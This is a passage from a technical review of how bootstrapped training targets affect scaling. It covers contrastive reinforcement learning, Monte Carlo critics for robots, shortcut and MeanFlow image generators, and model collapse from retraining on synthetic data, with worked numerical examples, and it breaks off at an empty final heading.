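Contrastive reinforcement learning removes the bootstrapped target. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for tasks in which the agent has to reach a given goal state. The critic learns to tell which future state belongs to which trajectory (a recorded sequence of states and actions).

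The critic has two networks. One maps a state and an action to a vector, and the other maps a possible future state to a vector. For each state and action in a training batch, the correct candidate is one state that came later in the same trajectory, and the wrong candidates are states from other trajectories. In one version, the critic scores each candidate by how close its vector is to the vector for the state and action.

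Suppose the true future state is at a distance of 1 and two wrong ones are at distances of 3 and 4. If the scores are the negative distances, the softmax function gives the true state a probability of

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.84

The true state's probability is 0.84, so the loss is −log 0.84, or about 0.17. If the true state were at a distance of 3 and the wrong ones at 1 and 4, its probability would be 0.11 and the loss about 2.2. Training therefore moves the lists of true pairs together and those of false pairs apart.

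This classifier also works as a value function. Training samples nearby future states more often than distant ones, at a rate set by the discount factor, so a state that usually follows soon after an action gets a high score. In the version that Park and colleagues used, the ideal score equals the logarithm of the Monte Carlo value plus a term that depends only on the goal. That term is the same for every action, so the agent can choose the action with the highest score. The training labels all come from the data rather than from the network's own predictions.

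### Networks with a thousand layers

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used this method to train much deeper networks than usual. The agents collected their own data on ten simulated tasks. Their networks combined skip connections, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish. The table shows how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal.

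| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Robot arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The relative gains range from 1.8-fold to about 1,000-fold, but the largest is over a near-zero baseline. With 64 layers, the humanoid still spent only 6% of its time near the goal in the big maze. Performance often jumped at a certain depth instead of rising steadily, for example at 8 layers for the four-legged robot in the big maze. In a U-shaped maze, the humanoid kept improving as the critic was deepened to 1,024 layers. The policy network had only 512 layers in that experiment because its training became unstable at 1,024.

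Depth also helped more than width. In three tasks, a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048. Bootstrapped critics, by contrast, had usually gained mostly from width.

To test whether depth alone explained the gains, Wang and colleagues also deepened the networks of SAC and TD3, which use bootstrapped targets. Neither method improved beyond four layers, and some versions got worse. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, d'Oleire Uquillas attributes the contrastive method's success partly to relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached by accident as if it had been the goal, so the network can learn from failed attempts. But the SAC and TD3 versions that used relabelling did not improve with depth either.

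Other results cast doubt on whether removing bootstrapping is enough to make performance scale with depth. Two supervised methods that imitate actions leading to a goal use no bootstrapping, but they failed on the humanoid and big-maze tasks at every depth tested, and only one improved with depth on an arm task. The contrastive method did much worse without layer normalisation. It also mostly failed to scale on fixed datasets, where going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered performance in two of three OGBench environments.

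The source of the data seems to matter. Wang and colleagues let one agent collect experience and trained a deep and a shallow network on it at the same time. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent had a deep network, but both did badly when it had a shallow one. Deeper networks therefore helped both by finding better data and by learning more from it. This doesn't fully explain the failures on fixed datasets, though, since a deep network should still be able to learn more from good recorded data.

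### Large critics trained on Monte Carlo returns

In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a large critic on Monte Carlo returns. A model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements controls their robots, which fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The critic is a separate network built on a 670-million-parameter model of images and text.

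The critic predicts how many steps remain until the task succeeds, scaled between −1 and 0. If a task takes at most 1,500 steps and a successful attempt has 300 left, the target is −0.2. Failed attempts get a large penalty. The critic divides this range into 201 bins and learns with a cross-entropy loss, as in the classification methods for Q-learning, but the target is the recorded outcome.

To judge an action, the method adds the rewards from the next few steps to the critic's estimate for the state those steps lead to, then subtracts its estimate for the starting state. If the result is high enough, the training example gets the label "Advantage: positive". The robot's policy learns from both good and bad labeled actions, and then acts with the positive label as its input. The critic's errors can produce wrong labels, but they do not become training targets for the critic.

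After training on the robots' own attempts and human corrections, the model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour for both espresso and varied laundry, and its failure rates on these tasks fell by about half. Amin and colleagues describe the Monte Carlo critic as less optimal than a Q-function but simple and very reliable. Their results show that a large critic of this kind can be useful on real robots, but not that it scales better than a bootstrapped one, because the main experiments don't compare critics of different sizes or Monte Carlo targets with bootstrapped ones.

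### What is lost without bootstrapping

Monte Carlo targets are noisier than bootstrapped ones. If each reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted return over a long episode has a standard deviation of about 7 at a discount factor of 0.99. More data averages out this noise but does not by itself remove a bias that bootstrapped targets keep passing on. Larger datasets should therefore favour Monte Carlo returns.

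Old data is also less useful, because Monte Carlo returns reflect only the behaviour that produced them. Physical Intelligence's critic, for example, learns the average value of human operators and earlier policies. It can show which actions were better than average, but it does not directly estimate how well the best available behaviour would do.

The most serious loss may be stitching, or combining parts of different trajectories. Suppose in one recording a robot moves from the door to a table and stops, and in another it moves from the window to the table and picks up a cup. Neither recording shows the whole route from the door to the cup. Q-learning can pass the value of the table back to the door, but the Monte Carlo return from the door is zero.

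A network that generalises well may reduce this disadvantage. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) reports that Monte Carlo methods can also stitch, and that larger critics generalise better with both kinds of target. Wang and colleagues also found that deeper networks generalised better. They trained a four-legged robot only on goals up to 3 units away, then tested it on more distant ones in a U-shaped maze. Networks with 4 layers reached only the easiest of these goals, 4 units away, while networks with 64 layers sometimes reached the hardest.

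### Lost directions or accumulated errors

Both explanations predict success without bootstrapping, so such success does not by itself favour either. Monte Carlo returns kept the rank from collapsing in the Atari experiments of Kumar and colleagues, but they also stop errors from passing between states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same factor of 100 appears in both explanations. Bootstrapping had the same effect as a penalty 100 times as large in the two-state kernel example, and it multiplies e by 100 in the error bound. Longer targets reduce both factors by the same amount.

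Contrastive learning is especially hard to interpret because its loss directly discourages rank collapse, whether or not bootstrapping would have caused one. A critic that gave all states the same features would do no better than chance at picking the true future state from the 512 candidates in a batch. Wang and colleagues found that deep networks spread out the features of states near the goal, while shallow ones bunched them together, but they did not measure rank.

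The combination lock results somewhat favour error accumulation as the explanation. A network that had lost rank would normally have trouble fitting its targets, yet one-step DQN fitted them about as well as the 64-step version. Its values were wrong because the targets were wrong, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. This doesn't rule out rank collapse, since a collapsed network may produce simple targets that are easy to fit, and Park and colleagues did not measure rank. But data-efficient Rainbow lost rank even with 20-step targets, which suggests longer targets may help for reasons other than preserving rank.

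Error accumulation explains less about why larger networks would do worse. Network size does not appear in the bound, and a larger network that fits its targets more closely should have a smaller e. Accumulated errors can explain why extra parameters bring little benefit on long tasks, but a fall in success from 46% to 6% would need a further cause, such as the attention collapse in TQL's experiments. Neither explanation can account for the contrastive networks that got worse with depth on fixed datasets, since their critics had no bootstrapped targets.

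## Image generators trained on their own intermediate predictions

Few-step image generators produce some of their own training targets, as Q-learning does, but their training involves no agent, rewards or actions. In the published tests, they kept improving as they grew to nearly 700 million parameters, which suggests that this bootstrapping does not by itself cause the loss of scaling.

### Why one-step generation invites bootstrapping

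Most of these generators build on flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into an image. Each training example is a mixture of a real image and random noise. A time t sets the proportions, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image:

x_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · image

The network receives the mixture and the time, and learns to predict the velocity, which is the image minus the noise. This target contains none of the network's own output. To generate a picture, the program starts from fresh noise and moves it in the predicted direction, one small step at a time.

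Large steps fail because the same mixture could have come from many images. Suppose the dataset contains only two one-pixel images, black (0) and white (1), which are equally common. From a noise value of 0.3, the velocity is −0.3 if the image is black and 0.7 if it is white. A network trained with squared error predicts the average, 0.2. A single full step would end at 0.5, a grey that appears in neither image.

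Small steps work better because the network can change its prediction at each step. As the pixel gets lighter, white becomes the more likely image and the predicted velocity rises. With exact velocities, the pixel moves from 0.30 to 0.42 in the first half of the path and from 0.42 to 1 in the second half. A network that covers the whole path in one step should therefore predict a velocity of 0.7. This target isn't directly available from the data, where a noise value of 0.3 is paired with black as often as with white.

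One way to get the target is to run all the small steps and record where they end, but with 128 steps this takes 128 network evaluations per training example. Bootstrapping needs fewer evaluations because it builds a long step from two shorter ones that the network has already learned.

### The rule of shortcut models

In the shortcut models of Frans and colleagues, the network also receives the size d of the step it should take. Its output s is the velocity for a step of that size:

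x_{t+d} = x_t + d · s(x_t, t, d)

One step of size 2d should end in the same place as two steps of size d:

2d · s(x_t, t, 2d) = d · s(x_t, t, d) + d · s(x_{t+d}, t + d, d)

Dividing by 2d gives the training target for the longer step:

s(x_t, t, 2d) = ½ · [ s(x_t, t, d) + s(x_{t+d}, t + d, d) ]

The target is the average of two velocities that the network itself predicts. In the one-pixel example, the correct velocities for the two half-steps are 0.24 and 1.16, and their average is the required 0.7. If the network wrongly predicted 0.96 for the second half-step, the target would be 0.6, and the network would learn a full step that ends at a light grey of 0.9.

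The step size doubles seven times from the smallest step to the full one. About three quarters of each batch has real-image targets. Frans and colleagues chose this share partly because real-image targets are noisier, since each pairs an image with random noise, and partly because each self-made target takes two extra network evaluations. With one quarter of the batch self-made, training takes about 16% more compute than ordinary flow matching.

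Several choices keep the loop stable. An averaged copy of the network's recent weights computes the targets, much like the target network in Q-learning. Training treats each target as fixed, so no gradient passes through it. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, was crucial early in training. The targets are mostly noise at that stage, and without weight decay the network could learn patterns from them that spoil its features.

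*REF-VC* (2025), a system that changes the voice in a recording, trains its network only on real targets at first, then gradually raises the share of self-generated targets to a quarter.

### The test of model size

Frans and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. They measured quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The table includes consistency training, an older bootstrapped method. The base networks are transformers with 12 layers and about 130 million parameters, and the large network has 676 million.

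| Model | 128 steps | 4 steps | 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, base | 17.3 | 108.2 | 324.8 |
| Consistency training, base | 42.8 | 43.0 | 69.7 |
| Shortcut model, base | 15.5 | 28.3 | 40.3 |
| Shortcut model, large | 3.8 | 7.8 | 10.6 |

*One Step Diffusion via Shortcut Models* reports that one-step generation kept improving as the network grew. The paper contrasts this with the loss of scaling reported for Q-learning and cautiously concludes that shortcut models avoid a drastic collapse despite their bootstrapping.

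Generation in 128 steps uses only the smallest step size, which the network learns from real images. Its FID fell by a factor of 4.1 between the base and the large model. Single-step generation, which depends on targets the network makes itself, improved almost as much, with FID falling by a factor of 3.8. If bootstrapping had harmed larger networks much more, the difference between these factors should have been considerably larger.

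Size may not explain the whole improvement. The paper lists 250 epochs (passes over the data) for the large model, while its standard ImageNet settings come to about 160. Good one-step generation also depends on accurate small steps, so part of the one-step gain may come from better training on real data rather than from bootstrapped training.

Researchers later found problems that the size test had not revealed. Guidance is a common way to improve pictures by exaggerating the difference a class label makes to the prediction. In *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that its effect multiplies with every doubling of the step size. With a guidance strength of 1.5, the full step has an effective strength of 1.5⁷, or about 17, which produces blurred images with oversaturated colours. Frans and colleagues describe using guidance only at the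 smallest step, which should prevent most of this, so the problem may depend on the implementation.

The averaged copy that computes the targets causes a different problem. A slow average gives stable targets but lags behind the network, which is then trained to match its own past behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a fast average for the targets and a slow one for generating images. They also added a new form of guidance, a loss that preserves fine detail, and a better pairing of noise with images. Together, the changes lowered one-step FID from 10.6 to 5.27 at about the same model size, so much of the original model's error could be avoided while still using self-made targets.

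### Consistency models and MeanFlow

Consistency models predict the finished image from any mixture of image and noise along the path. Training takes two mixtures of the same image and noise, one slightly cleaner than the other, and uses the network's prediction from the cleaner one as the target for the noisier one. The correct answer is known without the network only at the end of the path, where the input is already the finished image.

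Information about the finished image therefore has to spread back one small step at a time. Frans and colleagues note that a path of T steps needs a chain of T bootstrapped predictions in a consistency model, but only log₂ T in a shortcut model. They also note that the cleaner mixture is computed as if one particular image lay at the end of the path, although other images could have produced the same noisy mixture. This introduces a bias, and the resulting error accumulates from step to step.

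MeanFlow, which Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, replaces the chain of separate steps with a derivative. Its network predicts the average velocity u between a time t and a later time r. The average velocity multiplied by the time interval equals the distance travelled, which is the integral of the momentary velocity v:

(r − t) · u = ∫ v, from t to r

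If the starting point moves forward along the path for a moment, the remaining distance shrinks at the rate v. Differentiating both sides with respect to t therefore gives

−u + (r − t) · du/dt = −v

and so

u = v + (r − t) · du/dt

In the one-pixel example, the momentary velocity at the start is 0.2, and the average velocity for the rest of the path is rising at a rate of 0.5. The whole path remains, so the formula gives 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.7, the correct velocity for the full step.

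During training, v comes from a real image and its noise, and du/dt comes from the network. If r equals t, the derivative term vanishes, leaving the ordinary flow-matching target. The table shows what each kind of target contains when the method doesn't use guidance.

| Method | Real data in a self-made target | Model output in a self-made target | Share of fully real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | Only the starting mixture | Two shorter steps | About 75% |
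| Consistency training | A slightly cleaner mixture | The rest of the path | Only those for the last step of the path |
| MeanFlow | The momentary velocity | The change in average velocity | 75% in the best setting |

MeanFlow's guided version mixes some of the network's own prediction into v, so even a target with r equal to t contains network output.

MeanFlow also improved with size. On ImageNet, its one-step FID fell from 6.17 with 131 million parameters to 3.43 with 676 million. All four sizes trained for 240 epochs, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for shortcut models.

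### Noise in the targets of large models

MeanFlow's real velocities are noisy. In the one-pixel example, the network needs a velocity of 0.2, but each training example supplies either −0.3 or 0.7. This noise averages out in flow matching, but MeanFlow also uses the velocity to calculate the derivative, which can magnify the noise. *FlowConsist* (2026) argues that using these noisy velocities in place of the needed one is a problem for consistency models too, because it pulls targets away from the path that the generator should follow.

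Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of One-Step Diffusion via Shortcutting Flow Paths*, reduced the noise by averaging the velocities toward several images in a batch, weighting each image by how likely it is to have produced the mixture. At the start of the one-pixel path, black and white are equally likely, so a batch with one of each would give exactly 0.2. The calculation added less than 1% to the time per training step.

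They combined this with other changes to MeanFlow. For example, the network mainly learns steps that end at the finished image early in training, and learns steps with other endpoints later. The table shows the resulting one-step FID.

| Parameters | MeanFlow | Modified version | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131 million | 6.09 | 5.77 | 5.3% |
| 676 million | 3.43 | 2.85 | 16.9% |

With the large network, MeanFlow's FID levelled off late in training, while the modified version's kept improving. Doubling the modified version's training time lowered its FID further, to 2.53. MeanFlow's plateau suggests that the original method left some of the large network's capacity unused. It is not a loss of scaling, because it concerns longer training of one network, and the large MeanFlow model was still much better than the small one.

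Lin and colleagues suggest that noise mattered less to the small network because it had little capacity left to use. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the large network trained for twice as many steps and most tests of single changes used the small one. Drawing each batch from a single class of images explains little of the large network's gain, since it lowered the FID only from 2.92 to 2.85. In the small network, averaging the velocities in half the cases lowered the FID only from 6.09 to 5.98. The large network used averaged velocities in only a fifth of cases yet gained more, so the other changes or the longer training may have contributed much of its improvement.

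The noise in the target comes from the real images, not from the network's predictions. In the kernel model of repeated fitting, a larger share of outside signal always preserved more of the weak directions, but MeanFlow shows that outside signal can also be noisy enough to limit a network's performance.

### Removing the network from the target

Geng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Mean Flows*, set out to give MeanFlow a target that doesn't depend on the network. They rearranged its formula to put the momentary velocity on its own:

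v = u − (r − t) · du/dt

The network now supplies every term on the right-hand side, and the target on the left-hand side is the image minus the noise, as in flow matching.

Moving the term from one side to the other does not by itself change training. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, which stays the same. Training treats the derivative as fixed in both versions, so the gradients are also identical. The network's own output is still in the loss, but it is now part of the prediction.

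The improved version differs from the original in the direction along which it calculates the derivative. Calculating du/dt means moving the mixture slightly along its path, which requires a velocity. The original method uses the velocity towards the one image in the training example, while the improved version uses the network's own estimate, which in the one-pixel example would be close to 0.2 instead of −0.3 or 0.7. The calculation therefore relies more on the network but has less noise. For the examples that involve the derivative, the original loss fluctuated widely and did not fall during training, while the new one fell.

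As in Lin and colleagues' experiments, the larger network gained more. The new loss lowered the FID of the smallest model from 6.17 to 5.97, or 3%, and that of the largest from 3.43 to 2.99, or 13%. Geng, Lu and colleagues suspect that a larger network is better at estimating the velocity it needs. This would fit Fu and colleagues' results in Q-learning, where larger critics produced better targets. In both cases, a larger network would be safer to train on its own predictions.

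The target contains no network output unless it includes guidance, which adds the difference between the network's predictions with and without the class label. The best results all use guidance, so they still come from networks trained on targets made partly from their own predictions.

The next table compares the two methods by model size, with parameters in millions.

| Model | MeanFlow parameters | MeanFlow FID | Improved parameters | Improved FID |
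|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 131 | 6.17 | 89 | 3.39 |
| Medium | 308 | 5.01 | 174 | 2.27 |
| Large | 459 | 3.84 | 409 | 1.86 |
| Extra large | 676 | 3.43 | 610 | 1.72 |

Each increase in size helped with both methods, though the gains became smaller. The largest improved model also trained longer than the others, for 800 epochs instead of 640.

Most of the difference between the two methods has little to do with bootstrapping. For the base model, the best version of the new loss accounts for about 0.5 of the total 2.8 reduction in FID. More flexible guidance, a better way of feeding in labels and times, newer transformer components and longer training account for the rest.

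With two steps, the largest improved model reached an FID of 1.54. In June 2026, *Multimarginal flow matching with optimal transport potentials* still described the method as the state of the art for one- and two-step generation. But a generator can also reach a similar score without learning steps along a path. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* lists a one-step FID of 1.75 for a 12-layer drifting model, which has no time steps.

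### Why these loops may be safer than Q-learning

Errors in shortcut models accumulate over only a short chain of predictions. Suppose each fit leaves an error of at most e in the velocity. The target for a doubled step averages two predictions, so its error is also at most e, provided that starting from a slightly wrong point doesn't change the second prediction much. Fitting this target can add another e. After seven doublings, the error in the full step can reach 8e, whereas errors in Q-learning can reach 100e at a discount factor of 0.99.

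None of these studies isolated the effect of chain length. The base shortcut model beat consistency training in one step (FID 40.3 against 69.7), but the two methods also differ in their share of real targets. Lin and colleagues found that methods based on derivatives, such as MeanFlow, beat those with separate steps when trained under similar conditions. MeanFlow has no short chain, since its steps are infinitely small. Their summary lists the shortcut model without an averaged copy for its targets, so they may have tested a weaker version than the original. Still, MeanFlow's success shows that these loops can work without a short chain.

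Real data probably matter more, and this explanation has had a partial test. In shortcut models and MeanFlow, real images provide direct targets for the smallest steps everywhere along the path, whereas Q-learning has fully real targets only at the ends of episodes. Geng, Deng and colleagues varied the share of MeanFlow targets that contain network output. These are the one-step FIDs of a small network after 80 epochs without guidance:

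| Share of self-made targets | FID |
|---|---|
| 0% | 328.9 |
| 25% | 61.1 |
| 50% | 63.1 |
| 100% | 67.3 |

One-step generation required some bootstrapping. Mixing in fully real targets worked best, but the network did almost as well without them. Since every MeanFlow target still contains a real velocity, the experiment doesn't show what happens when a large share of targets comes from the network alone. It also used only one network size, so it can't show whether larger models need more real data.

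The order of training also seems to matter. *Understanding, Accelerating, and Improving MeanFlow Training* (2025) reports faster training and better one-step images when the network learns the momentary velocity first, then short intervals, and finally long ones. Each longer step then builds on shorter steps that are already fairly accurate. In Q-learning, by contrast, early targets come from values the network has hardly begun to learn.

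Image generators also never take a maximum over actions, which in Q-learning tends to select overestimates. A shortcut model averages its two predictions, so errors in opposite directions cancel. None of the image studies tested whether adding a maximum to a generator makes training unstable. The best evidence that the maximum matters comes from the DR3 experiments in reinforcement learning, where successive features aligned only if the target could use actions missing from the data.

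Finally, each image target has 4,096 numbers. These ImageNet models work on a compressed version of each picture, a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. A Q-learning target is a single number, and one feature per action can be enough to represent all the correct values. A generator whose features kept only a few directions could not produce varied pictures, and the collapse would show up in its training error.

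This argument is weaker for the last layer. The transformers divide the grid into two-by-two patches and give each patch its own list of features. In the base model, the output layer turns 768 features per patch into 16 numbers. Sixteen directions could therefore be enough there, even though the network as a whole has to carry much more information. None of these studies varied the size of the target while keeping the rest of the training the same.

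### Missing measurements of rank

None of these studies reports the effective rank of the features among its main results. Frans and colleagues inferred from image quality alone that no drastic collapse had occurred. FID gives some indirect evidence, because it gets worse if a generator produces too little variety. A collapse severe enough to remove whole kinds of images would probably have worsened the larger models' scores. A milder loss of rank could have gone unnoticed, since such a loss did no visible harm in some Q-networks.

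The closest evidence about the inside of these networks comes from compression. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* replaced all the layers of a MeanFlow model with two blocks of weights applied repeatedly, which cut the number of parameters from 459 million to 46.5 million. After further training, the small model had an FID of 4.04, almost the same as the original's 4.01. Shared weights could therefore do much of what the separate layers did. But this doesn't mean that the features had a low rank, since applying the same weights repeatedly can still produce features that vary in many directions.

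## Generative models retrained on their own samples

Model collapse, like rank collapse, involves repeated imperfect fitting, but each finished model passes its errors to the next through its samples. Rank collapse happens inside a network whose features carry over from one update to the next. A retrained generator often starts from new random weights, so only the samples can pass on the damage. That can be enough, since the Q-networks that Kumar and colleagues reinitialised also lost rank through their targets alone. Random sampling adds another source of error, because a sample may miss a rare kind of output by chance.

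*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) treats collapse in language models, image generators and reinforcement learning as a single process, a loss of entropy. Its language-model experiments measure the variety of the text and its perplexity (how badly a model predicts text), not the rank of the features. When a small model was retrained without real data and chose its words partly at random, its text kept some variety, but its perplexity rose steeply.

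### Refitting a bell curve

A bell curve is about the simplest generative model, with only a mean and a variance to learn. Draw n numbers from it, fit a new curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance to the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. They lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is a little too low on average:

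expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) · old variance

With 100 numbers per generation (n = 100), the variance is expected to fall by 1% each generation, which leaves about 37% of it after 100 generations. With n = 1,000, about 90% would be left.

A typical run loses more variance than this average suggests. With n = 100, half of all runs end with less than about 13% of the original variance, and a few runs with large variances raise the average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks to about 36% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run rather than on average, because developers train only one sequence of models.

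The mean also drifts. With 100 numbers, it moves by about a tenth of a standard deviation in the first generation, and later generations add further shifts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that with the n − 1 formula, this drift makes the expected error grow without limit, although people usually associate model collapse with the loss of variety.

In several dimensions, the expected variance shrinks at the same rate in every direction, which leaves the effective rank unchanged. In a single run, the variance shrinks faster in some directions than others by chance, so the rank of the samples can fall. With too few samples, the rank falls immediately. A hundred points in 200 dimensions vary around their mean in at most 99 directions, and no later generation can recover the other 101.

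### When parameters outnumber samples

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, analyse a case in which the loss of directions is worse for larger models. Each model is a list of d weights, and it labels an input by multiplying each number in the input by its weight and adding up the results. The next model is fitted to n new random inputs with these labels. If n is smaller than d, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the minimum-norm fit is the set with the smallest sum of squares.

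Suppose the true weights are (3, 4) and the only input is (1, 0), which gets the label 3. Any weights of the form (3, w) fit, and the minimum-norm choice is (3, 0), which loses the second weight. If the next input is (1, 1), the fitted weights give it the label 3, and the new minimum-norm fit is (1.5, 1.5). The sum of squared weights has fallen from 25 to 9 and then to 4.5.

In general, each refit keeps the part of the weights that lies in the n directions covered by the inputs and sets the rest to zero. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, a refit keeps n/d of the squared signal on average. After k refits this leaves

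(n/d)ᵏ

of the original. The table uses 500 samples per generation.

| Parameters | One refit | Three refits, new inputs | Three refits, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 1.6% | 25% |

The last column comes from another theorem in the same paper. If every generation uses the same inputs, the first refit removes every direction the inputs don't cover, and later refits remove nothing more. New inputs in each generation cause further losses because each set misses different directions. In self-distillation, by contrast, the inputs stay the same and repeated penalties shrink the signal.

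The calculation assumes noise-free labels, no real data after the start, and an exact minimum-norm fit. It also assumes every direction matters equally. In real data, a few directions often account for most of the variation, and a modest sample may be enough to preserve them.

The number d is also both the number of parameters in the model and the number of unknown weights in the true function, so raising it makes the task harder as well as the model larger. Even the first fit, on real data, loses half the signal with 1,000 parameters and three quarters with 2,000. Enlarging a neural network, by contrast, does not change the task. Large language models also usually train on far more words than they have parameters, although it is hard to say how many samples are enough for a network of many layers.

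The features in this example are the inputs, and their rank never changes. But the signal passed from model to model loses directions, much as repeated fitting in the kernel model of Q-learning weakened some patterns of reward while the features stayed fixed.

Data from other models can restore directions that a model has lost. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) analyses linear models that keep their own real data and also train on a shared pool of synthetic data. For example, the correct weight in some direction might be 1. Model A has no real data about that direction and starts at 0, while model B has such data and starts at 1. If the pool contains equal numbers of samples from both, A moves to 0.5. B also moves towards the pool's average, but its real data raise it again, and over many rounds both weights approach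 1. In experiments with language models, Vu and colleagues found that such exchanges can spread knowledge but also make the models more alike.

### Larger models trained on mixed data

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) separates model size from task size. In its theory, a fixed random layer turns d inputs into m features, and training adjusts only the output weights, so m can increase without changing the function to be learned. Each model trains once on a mixture of real and synthetic data.

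The simplest version of their result, for a linear model with many more samples than parameters, is

error ≈ σ² · d/n + p² · c²

where σ² is the noise in the labels, p the synthetic share of the data and c² a measure of how far the synthetic labels are from the correct ones. More data lowers the first term but not the second. With σ² = 1, 100 parameters and 10,000 samples, the first term is 0.01. If a tenth of the data is synthetic and c² is 1, the second term is also 0.01, and the error can't go below that however much data of the same mixture arrives.

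Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau "strong model collapse". They stress that one synthetic example in a thousand is enough to cause it. But with c² = 1, the plateau would then be at one millionth, a level the ordinary error would reach only with 100 million samples. "Collapse" here means a much milder problem than a model that produces nonsense.

The effect of model size depends on how the number of features compares with the number of training examples. When there are fewer features than examples, synthetic data that differ much from real data generally harm larger models more. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, where the two numbers are equal. Beyond it, larger models can reduce the damage, but they don't eliminate it.

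In simulations with 500 training examples, 50 of them synthetic, the largest models did best when the synthetic labels were good, but a medium-sized model did best when they were poor. Very small models were never best, because they also did badly on real data alone.

Results from neural networks were similarly mixed. Among two-layer networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from synthetic labels only, wider networks lost more accuracy. The language-model test used GPT-2 networks with 12, 18 and 24 layers (124 million to 204 million parameters), trained on children's stories generated by another GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters. The deeper networks predicted held-out stories better when trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the shallower ones did better with more than 30 billion.

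*Strong Model Collapse* interprets this reversal as support for the theory, since more data moves a network of a given size towards the side of the threshold where larger networks do worse. But a larger network may simply copy the generator's mistakes more exactly once it has enough samples. The range of sizes is also small, and these networks were trained on only one generation of synthetic data.

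These results show that larger models can do worse on synthetic data without rank collapse. In the theoretical model, the random layer never changes, so its features can't lose rank during training. The experiments with real networks measured test error, which doesn't show whether the features also changed.

### Keeping old data and adding new data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* explains the benefit of keeping earlier data with a linear model trained on T samples per generation, where T is larger than the number of parameters d. If each generation's samples replace the old ones, the error after k generations is

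σ²d / (T − d − 1) · k

If the samples accumulate, the last factor changes:

σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The i-th batch makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. With σ² = 1, 1,000 samples and 100 parameters, the error after ten generations is 1.11 if each batch replaces the earlier data and 0.17 if the batches accumulate. With 500 parameters, the errors are 10 and 1.6. In this setting, accumulation reduces the error by the same factor for large and small models, although the larger model has the larger error either way.

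The formula doesn't cover models with more parameters than samples. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) shows that mixing in fresh real data can prevent collapse in linear models of that kind.

The accompanying experiments trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short stories. Test error rose at every model size when new synthetic data replaced the old data, but stayed level or fell when the new data was added to the old. Adding data also gives later models larger training sets, so another test discarded the old data but generated more synthetic data each time. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, which means that keeping the old data has a benefit beyond increasing the amount of data.

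Image models did less well. Variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct images, eventually produced nearly the same face every time when they were trained on generated faces without any of the earlier data. When the earlier data was kept, test error still rose slowly. The faces continued to vary in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. This resembles the loss of weak directions under repeated fitting, although the evidence comes from test error and generated images, not from measurements of the models' features.

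Accumulation can also fail if the samples are less varied than the model that produced them. A language model's temperature controls how varied its samples are. At 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and at lower settings it favours the most likely words. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) reports that a small language model's error rose about 90 times as fast per generation at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1, where it hardly rose at all. But the language models in the story experiments did not get worse with accumulation, even at 0.3.

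For diffusion models, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculated how quickly fresh data removes old errors. If a share α of each training set is fresh real data, an error made m generations ago counts for only

(1 − α)^(2m)

of its original size. With 10% fresh data, about 12% of an error remains after ten generations. With 50%, only about a millionth does. If every generation adds the same error, the total levels off at about 5.3 times that error with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%, ignoring constant factors. The result requires each new error to be small, and the total can't reach zero as long as new errors keep arriving.

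In the main example from Khelifa and colleagues, which used artificial data in ten dimensions, training with 10% fresh samples made the generated points spread out more and more over 20 generations. With 90%, they stayed close to the true distribution. Model collapse can therefore increase variance, the opposite of what happens when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. The researchers measured the distance between the generated and true distributions, which rises whether the outputs spread out or narrow and gives no information about the rank of the network's features.

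### Whether collapse is likely in practice

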